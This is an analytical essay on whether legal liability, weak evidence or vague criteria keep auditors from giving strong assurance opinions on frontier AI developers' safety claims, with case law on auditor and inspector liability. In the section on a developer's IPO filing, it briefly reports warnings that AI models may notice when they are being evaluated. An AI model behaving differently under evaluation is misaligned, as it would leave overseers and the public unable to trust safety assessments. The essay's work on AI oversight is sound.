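# Auditor liability and the willingness to give high-assurance opinions on frontier AI safety

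## Assurance opinions, their levels and the liability question

An assurance opinion is a signed report in which an independent person or firm, the assurance provider, tells outsiders whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. A familiar example is the auditor's report on a company's annual accounts, which investors and lenders rely on because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Providers also report on subjects outside accounting, such as sustainability. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance over at least part of it.

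Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. They say they follow it, but outsiders find this hard to check because the evidence is in unreleased model versions, internal logs and records of staff decisions. An assurance provider with access to this material could sign an opinion for customers, investors, insurers or regulators to use. If the opinion proved wrong, some of those people might sue the provider for sums unrelated to its fee.

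No court appears to have ruled on such an opinion so far, and few strong ones exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described assessments lasting a few weeks, with restricted access, as the peak of current practice. Fear of lawsuits may explain the scarcity, and some proposals for the legal protection of AI auditors assume that it does. But auditors may also be unable to gather the evidence, or may lack criteria precise enough to judge against. A cap on damages would address only the fear of lawsuits.

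### The parts of an engagement

ISAE 3000 (Revised), a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, governs assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. National bodies reissue it for their members, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes its own attestation standards, whose core sections are based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. Many of the differences between the AICPA standards and ISAE 3000 are in terminology.

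In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that it followed its release procedure for model X. Assurance on this claim involves three parties. The developer is responsible for what happened before the release, and here it also makes the claim. The assurance provider examines the claim. The intended users, such as a bank that wants to build a product on the model, read the provider's report. If the work served only the developer, it would be consulting.

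The criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim, here the written steps of the release procedure. Evidence might include test results, dated approvals, system logs and interviews with the people who made the decision. The provider then signs and dates a report that identifies the criteria, summarises the work and states a conclusion. The provider is solely responsible for that conclusion, even if it hired machine-learning experts to do part of the testing.

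The developer does not always have to make a claim first. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) lets a provider do the measurement and give an opinion on the result. An outside laboratory that runs its own dangerous-capability tests on a model is in roughly this position.

### Three kinds of report

In a reasonable assurance engagement, which the AICPA calls an examination, the provider gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, which the AICPA calls a review, the provider does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests the claim is wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the provider carries out specified checks and reports the findings without a conclusion. The AICPA counts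 all three as attestation engagements, according to its definitions in guidance from CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, but ISAE 3000 does not treat agreed-upon procedures as assurance.

| Engagement | Typical work on the claim about model X | Sample wording | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Test whether the release controls worked; check records against independent evidence | "In our opinion, the developer followed its release procedure for model X in all material respects." | High confidence in the claim, short of certainty |
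| Limited assurance | Interview staff, read the release file, pursue anything that looks wrong | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer departed materially from its release procedure for model X." | Narrower work turned up no sign of a material breach |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Count the approvals in the release file and compare their dates with the release date | "The file held all five approvals that the procedure calls for. One bore a date two days after the release." | Those facts only; the reader must decide what they mean |

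Reasonable assurance takes considerably more work than limited assurance. For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the provider must understand the developer's internal controls over the claim, evaluate their design and confirm that they exist by some means beyond asking the staff who run them. If it plans to rely on the controls, it must also test that they operated. With model X, that could mean checking whether the release system blocks a launch when an approval is missing. For limited assurance, the provider identifies the areas where a material error is likely and focuses its work there. It can rely more on interviews and broad comparisons, and examine fewer items.

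If a provider of limited assurance learns of something that suggests the claim may be materially wrong, it must do further work until it can settle the point. A provider carrying out agreed-upon checks has no such duty to widen its work, because the client and any other party to the agreement have chosen the checks. For the late approval in the table, a provider of limited assurance would have to go back to the developer with questions, while a provider with an agreed list of checks could record the date and stop.

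Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just enough to give a reader meaningful added confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. Two reports with identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the provider has to describe what it did and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

Reasonable assurance also has limits, because providers test samples, controls can fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An opinion on a process covers only the period examined, so it doesn't show that the process will keep working. This matters more for AI than for annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

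A provider that cannot give a clean report can still qualify its conclusion ("except for" one matter), give an adverse conclusion that the claim is wrong, or disclaim a conclusion because it could not get the evidence. These options matter for the liability question because a provider has to give reasons for a qualification or disclaimer, but usually not for refusing the job.

### What a provider needs before it accepts

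Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, the provider must establish that it is independent and has a team with the right competence, that the parties' roles are suitable, that the subject can be identified and measured consistently, and that the engagement has a rational purpose. It must also establish that suitable criteria exist and that it can obtain the evidence it needs. These last two conditions are the hardest to meet for AI safety.

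Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the hardest of these to meet, because different competent providers using the criteria in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "Model X is safe" does not qualify because two careful examiners with the same file could disagree about what "safe" means. "The developer ran the four evaluations in its procedure on the final version of model X, and the safety committee recorded a decision before release" comes much closer to qualifying. A developer may write its own criteria, provided they do not produce a misleading report, so a company's safety framework could in principle serve, depending on how precisely the company wrote it. A provider that finds suitable criteria for only part of a subject can report on that part alone.

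The provider must also expect to obtain the evidence its conclusion needs. Written statements from the developer are necessary but never sufficient. If the developer's restrictions on access would force the provider to disclaim a conclusion, the provider must decline the engagement unless the law requires it to accept. Claims about the future are even harder to assure because there is less objective evidence for them.

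Under these conditions, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a provider cannot properly respond to a vague benchmark by softening the wording of its conclusion. The provider also may not switch an engagement from reasonable to limited assurance because it could not obtain enough evidence for the stronger opinion. In that case, it has to qualify its conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. A change in what the users need, or a misunderstanding about the nature of the engagement, can justify a switch.

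These judgments seem difficult in practice when the subject is new. South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, issued separate guidance, *SAAEPS 1* (2018), to help providers decide whether a sustainability engagement has a rational purpose, an appropriate subject and suitable criteria. Sustainability reporting already had years of published frameworks by then, whereas frontier AI safety has had less time to develop them.

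### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, "limited assurance", an auditor spends weeks or a few months on one system, mostly works through the model's API, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months, and the auditor gets deeper access, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests. AAL-3, "high assurance", is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models and authority to examine anything of concern. AAL-4, "very high assurance", adds continuous verification that could catch a well-resourced company trying to deceive its auditors. The rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3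 and AAL-4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They thought that with significant early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

The AAL labels do not exactly match the accounting terms. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but the paper that defines it acknowledges that an AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Its heavy reliance on company statements is also hard to reconcile with the ISAE 3000 rule that such statements are never sufficient on their own. AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, but under ISAE 3000 a misstatement can be intentional, so a provider of reasonable assurance cannot simply ignore the possibility of deliberate falsehoods.

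The two scales also measure different things. An accounting level describes confidence in a particular claim, however narrow, while the AALs combine confidence with breadth, and the higher ones extend toward the risk of the whole company. In one sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the company "followed" its release gate for a single deployment, which is much like a positive opinion on the claim about model X. The infeasibility of AAL-3 therefore does not show that reasonable assurance is impossible for frontier AI. A provider might be able to give it on a narrow, well-documented claim even if nobody could give it on the safety of the whole company.

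### Unwilling or unable

A provider that has examined the release file for model X may be unwilling to give a positive opinion because it fears claims from people who rely on the report. It may also be unable to give one, either because it lacks the logs that would show what happened or because the release procedure requires "adequate testing" without indicating what would be adequate.

The cleanest way to tell these explanations apart is to change one condition and hold the rest constant. A test for fear of claims would keep the same file and criteria but reduce the provider's exposure, for example through a statute that caps damages, an insurer that takes on the risk, or a report that goes only to the developer's board. If the provider then signs based on the same work, liability was holding it back. If it still declines when fully protected, something else is stopping it.

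If a developer opens its logs and the provider then signs, with its legal exposure unchanged, the obstacle was a shortage of evidence. Even before the logs are opened, a provider that lacks evidence can usually name the record it is missing. To test whether vague criteria are the obstacle, the parties can replace "adequate testing" with a list of named evaluations and pass marks. Until someone does that, two competent examiners with full access and immunity could still reach opposite conclusions. A provider that applies ISAE 3000 properly should refuse even limited assurance on the vague claim, though it might report on any part with a precise benchmark.

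Providers often refuse reasonable assurance but offer limited assurance on the same claim. Unsuitable criteria are not a valid reason for that choice, because both levels require suitable criteria. The provider may fear being sued, but it may also have expected from the start to find enough evidence only for the weaker conclusion, or the client may want a cheaper report. The motive is even harder to infer when a provider offers only agreed-upon procedures, because this avoids the need for criteria that support a conclusion and also leaves less of an opinion for anyone to sue over.

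Real cases are messier than the test because the causes interact. Under ISAE 3000, the risk that determines how much evidence a firm needs excludes the firm's own litigation losses. A firm that fears a lawsuit may still demand far more evidence than the standard does, then sincerely report that the evidence is insufficient. A vague criterion can also worry a firm because a court might read it differently after an accident. In both cases, liability would be causing what looks like an inability to give the opinion. One way to detect this is to check whether the same firm accepts the same evidence for a private report but rejects it for a public one.

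If a firm signs an opinion after its liability exposure falls, that shows liability affected the decision, but not that the opinion was warranted. The firm may simply have become careless about a claim it could never support. To judge whether the opinion was warranted, one would want to know whether the firm did as much work as before and whether its opinions proved as accurate.

Providers' stated reasons deserve less weight than their behavior when conditions change. A firm asking a legislature for protection has a motive to blame lawsuits, and a firm that wants to keep a client has a motive to blame the state of the subject. Behavior can also be hard to interpret, because laws tend to change several conditions at once, for instance by introducing liability and requiring assurance on a new, poorly defined subject on the same day.

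Even a complete absence of reports may not mean that providers fear liability. In 2025 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed allowing qualified and disclaimed conclusions in a review when the provider cannot get all the evidence, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The change would apply to reports dated on or after 15 December 2026. Without those options, a provider may have to withdraw, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because records were missing or because it feared liability.

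## Court rulings on what clients, lenders and investors can claim from an auditor

A provider's legal risk from a wrong opinion depends on who can sue and what they have to prove. Judges have settled most of these questions in disputes over company accounts, and a court considering an AI safety opinion would probably start with those rulings. Negligence means taking less care than a competent professional would. Fraud means asserting something without believing it, or claiming knowledge that one does not have. Courts let a wide range of people sue over fraud, so most of the argument has been about who can sue over negligence.

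### Ultramares and the New York test

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer that depended on borrowed money, hired the accountants Touche, Niven to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern would show it to lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them which lenders would see it or how much they might lend. The certified balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, although the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, required a certified balance sheet before making any loans to Stern. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury later found the accountants negligent and awarded Ultramares about $187,600.

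In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. An employee of Stern, the audited company, had added $706,843 of fictitious customer debts to the ledger by hand. A junior accountant included the amount in the total and put off checking it, and apparently nobody ever checked it. The 17 invoices behind the entry had no shipping numbers. The accountants had also found errors of about $304,000 in an inventory of $347,000, and had learned that Stern had pledged the same debts to several banks at once.

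The court still threw out the negligence award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that one slip could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He accepted that a duty of care can extend to an outsider when the purpose of the work is to serve that outsider. His court had earlier held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans because the seller had ordered the certificate of weight for the buyer's use, whereas Stern's audit certificate was mainly for Stern's own benefit. Cardozo also said a wider duty would cover lawyers who certify bonds and companies that insure land titles, and he thought such a large change should come from a legislature.

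The accountants still had to face a new trial for fraud. Their certificate stated as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and as an opinion that it gave a true view of the company's finances. Under *Ultramares*, an accountant who certifies a fact as known, without knowing it, can be liable for fraud even if he believes it. An opinion can also be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the signer cannot have believed it. The accountants said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that the sample included any of the 17.

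*Ultramares* seems to matter for the choice between kinds of report. A provider that carries out agreed-upon procedures gives no opinion, but each finding it reports is a statement of fact about what it saw. If it reports that a release file contains five approvals but never opened the file, *Ultramares* would protect it less than it would protect a provider that gave a careless but honest opinion.

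In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), New York's highest court restated the test for when a lender can sue an accountant for negligence. The accountant must have known that the report was for a particular purpose, known that a particular party was meant to rely on it, and done something that linked the accountant to that party. The court dismissed the claim of a lender that had only relied on the audited accounts. It let another lender's claim proceed because that lender alleged that the auditor knew it was the client's main source of credit and had dealt with it directly and often. In a later case, an unsolicited phone call from a lender was not enough. An auditor in New York can therefore limit its exposure to negligence claims quite well by being careful about whom it deals with.

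### Wider tests in the rest of the United States

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often adopt, takes a middle position. Under section 552, a careless supplier of information is liable to a limited group of people whom the supplier intends to guide or knows its client intends to guide. These people must have lost money in the transaction the supplier had in mind or a very similar one.

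An auditor can be liable to people who rely on its report even if it does not know their names. If a client tells its auditor that it will use the report to get a $50,000 loan from one bank and then borrows from another, the auditor can still be liable to the second bank. It is not liable if it agreed to the work on the understanding that only one named bank would receive the report. It is also not liable if the transaction changes in a way that greatly increases the risk, as when a trader who was thinking of selling goods to the client on credit instead buys a controlling stake in the client. An auditor that does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose is generally not liable to lenders, even though it knows that lenders read such reports.

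The New Jersey Supreme Court extended auditors' liability furthest in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). It let buyers of stock sue an auditor that had approved fraudulently prepared accounts. Under its test, auditors owed a duty to everyone they should reasonably expect to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The judges expected auditors to work more thoroughly, buy insurance and pass most of the cost on to clients. Few other courts agreed, and a ruling excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm* described the test as "generally disfavored". New Jersey's legislature narrowed it in 1995.

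The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) deserves the closest reading here because the judges argued directly about whether wide liability makes auditors refuse work, and because several frontier developers are based in California. The case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable computer. By the autumn of 1982, Osborne was selling $10 million worth a month. Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on accounts that showed a $69,000 profit for that year, and its partner in charge delivered 100 printed copies to the company. Investors bought shares, or lent money in return for rights to buy shares, ahead of a planned public offering. Osborne was bankrupt by September 1983.

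The investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and thought the true result was a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to the board about weak controls, but his superiors did not send one. After a 13-week trial, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, found professional negligence, and awarded about $4.3 million.

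A majority of the California judges overturned the award and set three rules. Only the client can sue for general negligence in the audit. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation (a false statement made without reasonable grounds) only if the auditor intended its report to influence them in a specific transaction or type of transaction. The auditor counts as intending this if it knows "with substantial certainty" that they will rely on the report in that transaction. Anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable can sue for fraud.

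The majority reasoned that the client writes the accounts, controls most of the evidence and decides who sees the report, yet after a collapse the auditor is often the only party left with money. It considered the link between the audit and investors' losses weak, because investors had many other reasons to back Osborne. It also thought they were experienced enough to protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own audit or asking the company for better terms. Finally, it thought that auditors facing wider liability might respond by "reducing audit services in fledgling industries", because they expect to be sued if a client fails, however careful they were.

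Frontier AI could be called a fledgling industry, so this last argument is close to the claim that liability explains the scarcity of strong safety opinions. But the argument was a prediction, and the majority relied largely on law review articles for its own view, even though it objected that nobody had shown it data showing that liability improves audits. An appeals court had adopted the wider rule for California in 1986, and Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, was not persuaded that the rule had made audits significantly harder to get or was likely to.

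The majority counted at least nine states that followed *Ultramares* or a similar rule, and at least 17 state and federal decisions that endorsed the Restatement rule. Only three state supreme courts had favoured foreseeability. Courts have therefore mostly rejected the open-ended negligence liability that auditors feared. Even so, Arthur Young signed its opinion in February 1983, and the ruling that freed it from the negligence award did not come until August 1992.

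### Hedley Byrne and Caparo in England

English law reached a similar result through different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's customers. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, accepted that someone who gives careless advice can owe a duty to a person they have no contract with, if they have taken responsibility for the advice. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

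In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords applied this principle to auditors. Fidelity, a listed maker of electrical equipment, announced disappointing profits in May 1984, and its share price fell from 143p in March to 63p by early June. Caparo began buying shares, and bought more after Fidelity sent out its audited accounts on 12 June. It held 29.9% by early July and took over the company in the autumn. Caparo then sued the auditor, Touche Ross, claiming that the accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of over £400,000.

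The courts first had to decide whether Touche Ross would have owed Caparo any duty if these allegations were true. The trial judge held that it would not. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that an auditor owes a duty to individual shareholders but not to outside investors. The House of Lords then ruled that Touche Ross owed no duty to Caparo as either a shareholder or an outside investor. An adviser is liable for this kind of loss only to a known recipient who relies on the advice for a specific purpose that the adviser knew about. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could use their collective rights at the company's general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares, even in an obvious takeover target.

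The focus on purpose could help a provider whose safety audit is compulsory. If a statute required the audit for a regulator's use, the provider could argue that investors who read it were using it for a different purpose. A statute that named customers or investors as intended readers would weaken that argument.

### Claims by the developer

The client can sue most easily because it has a contract with the auditor. *Ultramares* left intact the accountants' duty of care to their client, Stern, and *Bily* let clients sue for general negligence. *Ultramares*, *Bily* and *Caparo* all concerned reports that were too favourable, but a client can also complain that a report was too harsh.

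Suppose a provider reports that a developer skipped a required evaluation before releasing model X, and a bank then cancels its contract with the developer. If the evaluation took place and the provider carelessly overlooked the record, the developer could sue for the lost contract. It would have to prove that the provider took less care than it had promised or than its profession expects, that the finding was wrong, and that the finding caused the bank to cancel. If the report was public, the developer might also sue for defamation. The provider would win if the finding was true, and would have a good defense if the developer had withheld the record.

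A developer could also sue over a favourable opinion, arguing that a careful examination would have caught a fault in time to fix it. This claim is harder to bring if the developer's executives hid the fault. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court generally treated managers' fraud as the company's own and refused to let the company recover from an auditor that failed to catch it.

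So the risk of lawsuits pushes providers away from strong positive opinions, but it might also lead a provider to soften a negative finding for fear that its client will sue. But the client signs the engagement contract, so the provider can negotiate with it in advance over damages, access to records and responsibility for errors in them. The provider has no such contract with outside readers of the report.

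### Expert liability in a public offering

US securities law gives investors claims that do not depend on the negligence tests above. The most demanding of these for a provider is expert liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to registration statements. A company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public.

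Under Section 11, a buyer of the shares can sue an accountant, an engineer, an appraiser or anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", but only if the company named that person, with their consent, as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement or a report used in connection with it. Under SEC rules, a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report and attributes it to the expert must file the expert's written consent. An accounting firm that gives a safety opinion would probably count as an expert. It is less clear whether a specialist AI testing group would, because AI safety assessment is not yet an established profession, but if the group consented to be called an expert, its status would be hard to dispute.

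The buyer then has to prove that the expert's part of the document misstated a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor, or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. The buyer does not have to prove negligence or intent, or usually even reliance on the statement.

The burden then moves to the provider. For the due diligence defence, it must prove that it made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds to believe that its statement was true, and did believe it. It must hold this belief when the registration statement takes effect, which can be months after the provider signed. An opinion that the developer followed its safety framework from January to June covers a fixed period, so later changes to the model do not make it false. But if a whistleblower came forward in September, the provider could not rely on what it honestly believed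 in July. Someone would have to do more checking just before the offering.

The majority in *Bily* thought Section 11 was fairer to auditors than open-ended negligence liability, because under Section 11 auditors know they are speaking to the public and damages cannot exceed the size of the offering. An auditor can also reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the share price to fall. But the limit on damages is high for AI companies. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites estimates that value Anthropic at $1.5–2 trillion in its planned offering. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion sold 3% of its shares, the limit would be $45 billion, thousands of times the likely fee for even the most thorough audit.

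### Fraud on investors and the 1995 Reform Act

Investors who cannot use Section 11 may be able to sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. They must prove a material false statement, reliance on it, a loss that it caused and a guilty state of mind. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a brokerage who had lost money in a fraud run by its president argued that a competent auditor would have uncovered it. The US Supreme Court ruled that negligence was not enough. Lower courts have since accepted recklessness, but only an extreme kind close to knowing that the statement is false.

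In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue someone who only helped others commit fraud. A provider that tests a model privately and signs nothing for outsiders is therefore hard for investors to sue, though the SEC can still act against people who knowingly or recklessly help a fraud. Investors can sue a provider over an opinion it publishes under its own name. The ruling gives providers a reason to prefer private advice to public opinions, even when both are based on the same work.

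The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave defendants more protection. Investors must now set out facts that strongly suggest a guilty state of mind before they can demand internal documents. The Act also introduced proportionate liability, which generally limits what defendants owe to their share of the loss if they did not knowingly break the law. Suppose investors lose $1 billion, and a jury finds a reckless provider 10% responsible and a bankrupt developer 90% responsible. The provider owes $100 million and may have to pay up to 50% more toward the developer's unpaid share, for a total of $150 million. Investors of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth can recover more. A later section covers research on how the Act affected audit reports.

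Experts under Section 11 do not get this protection, because Congress extended proportionate liability in those cases only to a company's outside directors. In the same example, an expert that failed to prove due diligence could owe the full $1 billion if the offering was at least that large, and its right to recover from the bankrupt developer would be worth little.

The Act also created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. It protects the company, and can protect an outside reviewer hired by the company when the reviewer speaks on the company's behalf. It applies if the statement comes with meaningful warnings, or if the investor fails to prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the safe harbour would be of little use to someone giving a safety opinion in one. It also would not cover an opinion about what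 a developer did last year, because such an opinion is not forward-looking.

### When an opinion counts as false

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), investors sued a pharmacy company that had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the speaker did not believe it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it is misleading because the speaker left out facts about its basis. As an example of such an omission, the Court described a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

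Lower courts have applied *Omnicare* to auditors, which removes much of the risk for a provider that does its work properly but makes an honest mistake. Investors would have to show that the provider lacked the basis its report led readers to expect. For a safety opinion, they might show that the provider inspected no logs, or that it knew of a colleague's unresolved objection and did not disclose it.

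Two rulings on the accounting firm BDO show that a standard phrase in an audit report can determine whether a fraud claim by investors goes ahead. BDO certified that its audit of AmTrust, an insurance company that later corrected its accounts, had followed the standards of the US audit regulator. Investors alleged that BDO had signed its opinion before finishing essential parts of the work. In August 2023 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the dismissal of the fraud claim because it considered the certification too general to matter to investors. Former SEC officials and the SEC itself objected to the reasoning. In December 2024 the same court issued a new opinion that revived the claim, because investors care whether an audit met professional standards.

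The second ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether BDO had committed fraud. Still, a safety assessor that knowingly writes a false statement such as "we conducted our work in accordance with ISAE 3000" should assume that investors can sue over it. Assessors can avoid this risk by finishing the work or describing it accurately.

### One safety opinion on a website and in a prospectus

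In a hypothetical case, a private developer in California hires a provider to examine whether it followed its safety framework from January to June. The provider gives reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the developer followed its safety framework in all material respects." The developer puts the report on its website in July and cites it in a prospectus in November. In December, it emerges that staff skipped a required evaluation of model X in April and that the logs would have shown this. The share price drops, and customers cancel projects that depended on the model.

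| Who sues | What they must prove against the provider | What limited assurance would change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The provider took too little care and this caused a loss | The provider promised less work, so it breaks the contract less easily |
| A bank that the provider knew would use the report to decide on a contract | A false statement without reasonable grounds, and justified reliance in that decision; New York also requires conduct linking the provider to the bank | Falsity and justified reliance are harder to prove |
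| A stranger who read the website and bought private shares | Usually fraud, including reliance on the report | A false account of the work could still be fraud |
| A buyer in the public offering, if the provider consented to be named as an expert | A material false or misleading statement in the opinion; the provider must then prove due diligence | Less work may count as reasonable, but expert liability remains |
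| A buyer in the public offering, if the provider did not consent | Fraud under Rule 10b-5 | As for the stranger |

In July the provider's exposure to claims is fairly narrow, because a general website audience looks more like the readers of a routine annual audit than like the limited group in section 552. The bank has a stronger claim if the provider knew about the bank's decision. This creates a tension with assurance practice, because identifying the intended users and their decision more precisely makes it easier for those users to sue. The provider can reduce the risk by restricting the report to named readers, or by stating that nobody else may rely on it.

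Citing the opinion in the prospectus changes the provider's liability much more. If the provider consents to being cited as an expert, every buyer in the offering can sue it, and it has to explain why its investigation was reasonable even though it missed available logs. Without its consent, these buyers can sue it only for fraud. A provider that is willing to give the opinion for the website but refuses to let the developer cite it as expert work, on the same evidence and criteria, is probably worried about liability. It might also refuse because it doesn't want to pay for another round of checks before the offering, so it would help to ask whether it would consent if the developer paid for them.

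Limited assurance would reduce the provider's legal exposure but not eliminate it. "Nothing has come to our attention" is partly a statement of fact about what the provider knew. If an employee had told the provider about the skipped evaluation and it had not followed up, the statement would be false, and investors would have a strong case for fraud. The SEC has exempted some reports from expert liability, including accountants' reviews of interim accounts, but those exemptions do not cover AI safety reports. A provider that wants to avoid Section 11 liability would therefore gain more by withholding consent than by weakening its conclusion.

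Courts treat claims for physical injury differently from claims for lost money. The next section covers claims by people who suffer physical injury because of model X.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's public offering may be the first real test of how a frontier developer uses outside safety work in such an offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it filed publicly on 26 October. It is still unclear whether that filing or the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, cites an outside safety assessment.

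Press reports show how cautiously Anthropic describes its own knowledge. In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its models may notice when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The public version runs to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. In it, Anthropic warned that AI progress could outrun its ability to evaluate new models (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also described release decisions as judgement calls and said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It told investors that people harmed by its models might sue it (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

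These warnings help protect Anthropic against investors who later claim it hid the risks. They also give an outside provider a reason unrelated to lawsuits to refuse a broad opinion on model safety, because the developer itself doubts what its evaluations can show. They give little reason to refuse a narrow opinion on whether staff ran those evaluations.

After reading the filing, thezvi expected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, where they would have more material to work with. To quote their conclusions as expert opinion in a registration statement, Anthropic would have to file their written consent, and the public could see who had agreed to be named.

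## Court rulings on inspectors and certifiers after physical harm

If model X recommends that a nurse give a patient a fatal dose, or helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the victims will probably have no contract with the developer or with the provider that signed an opinion on the model, and many will never have heard of the opinion. Courts have blocked most negligence claims against auditors by third parties who lost money, as in *Ultramares* and *Caparo*, but they more readily allow claims for physical injury. Company auditors rarely face injury claims, so the closest precedents involve organisations that test products or inspect ships, medical devices and dams.

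### Section 324A and its three routes

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. If that person works carelessly and someone else suffers physical harm, the victim may have a claim. The section does not cover purely financial losses.

Suppose a building owner hires an inspector to check a lift. The inspector overlooks a worn cable, and the lift falls with a visitor inside. Section 324A, which an opinion in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson* quotes, gives the visitor three possible routes to liability:

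- The inspector's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The inspector had taken over a duty that the owner owed to the visitor.
- The harm happened because the owner or the visitor relied on the inspection.

The visitor needs only one of these, even if they didn't know about the inspection. Even on the third route, it is enough that the owner relied on the inspection, for example by cancelling its own checks.

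Courts disagree about what it means to increase a risk. If an inspector carelessly misses a worn lift cable, the cable stays as worn as before. A visitor hurt when it fails is worse off than if the inspector had been careful, but perhaps no worse off than if nobody had inspected the lift. A Delaware court ruling on inspections takes a narrow view, requiring a physical change to the surroundings or a material change in the circumstances. This matters for AI because an auditor's opinion does not change the model it describes.

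### A fire extinguisher and a pair of shoes

Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when an extinguisher that a colleague was using exploded and injured him. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), he sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in the US District Court for the District of Delaware. UL, a non-profit testing organisation, had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards. It asked the judge to dismiss the claim against it because it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead.

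The judge refused. UL had set construction standards meant to make extinguishers safe for anyone who used one, and the county's fire code allowed an official to accept an extinguisher because UL had listed it. Under the first route in section 324A, the judge thought a careless approval had "obviously" increased the risk, because he compared it with the risk if UL had been careful. The court had found no earlier ruling on the liability of a testing company.

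The judge in *Hempstead* assumed, without deciding, that UL was careless, and sent the case to trial. UL maintained that its standards were sound and that the manufacturer had joined the metal parts badly. This could have been a good defence, because UL let manufacturers test their own products and attach its label, and visited the factory only to check how well their inspections worked. Similarly, an AI auditor may have examined a developer's release procedure properly even if the developer later made a mistake in following it.

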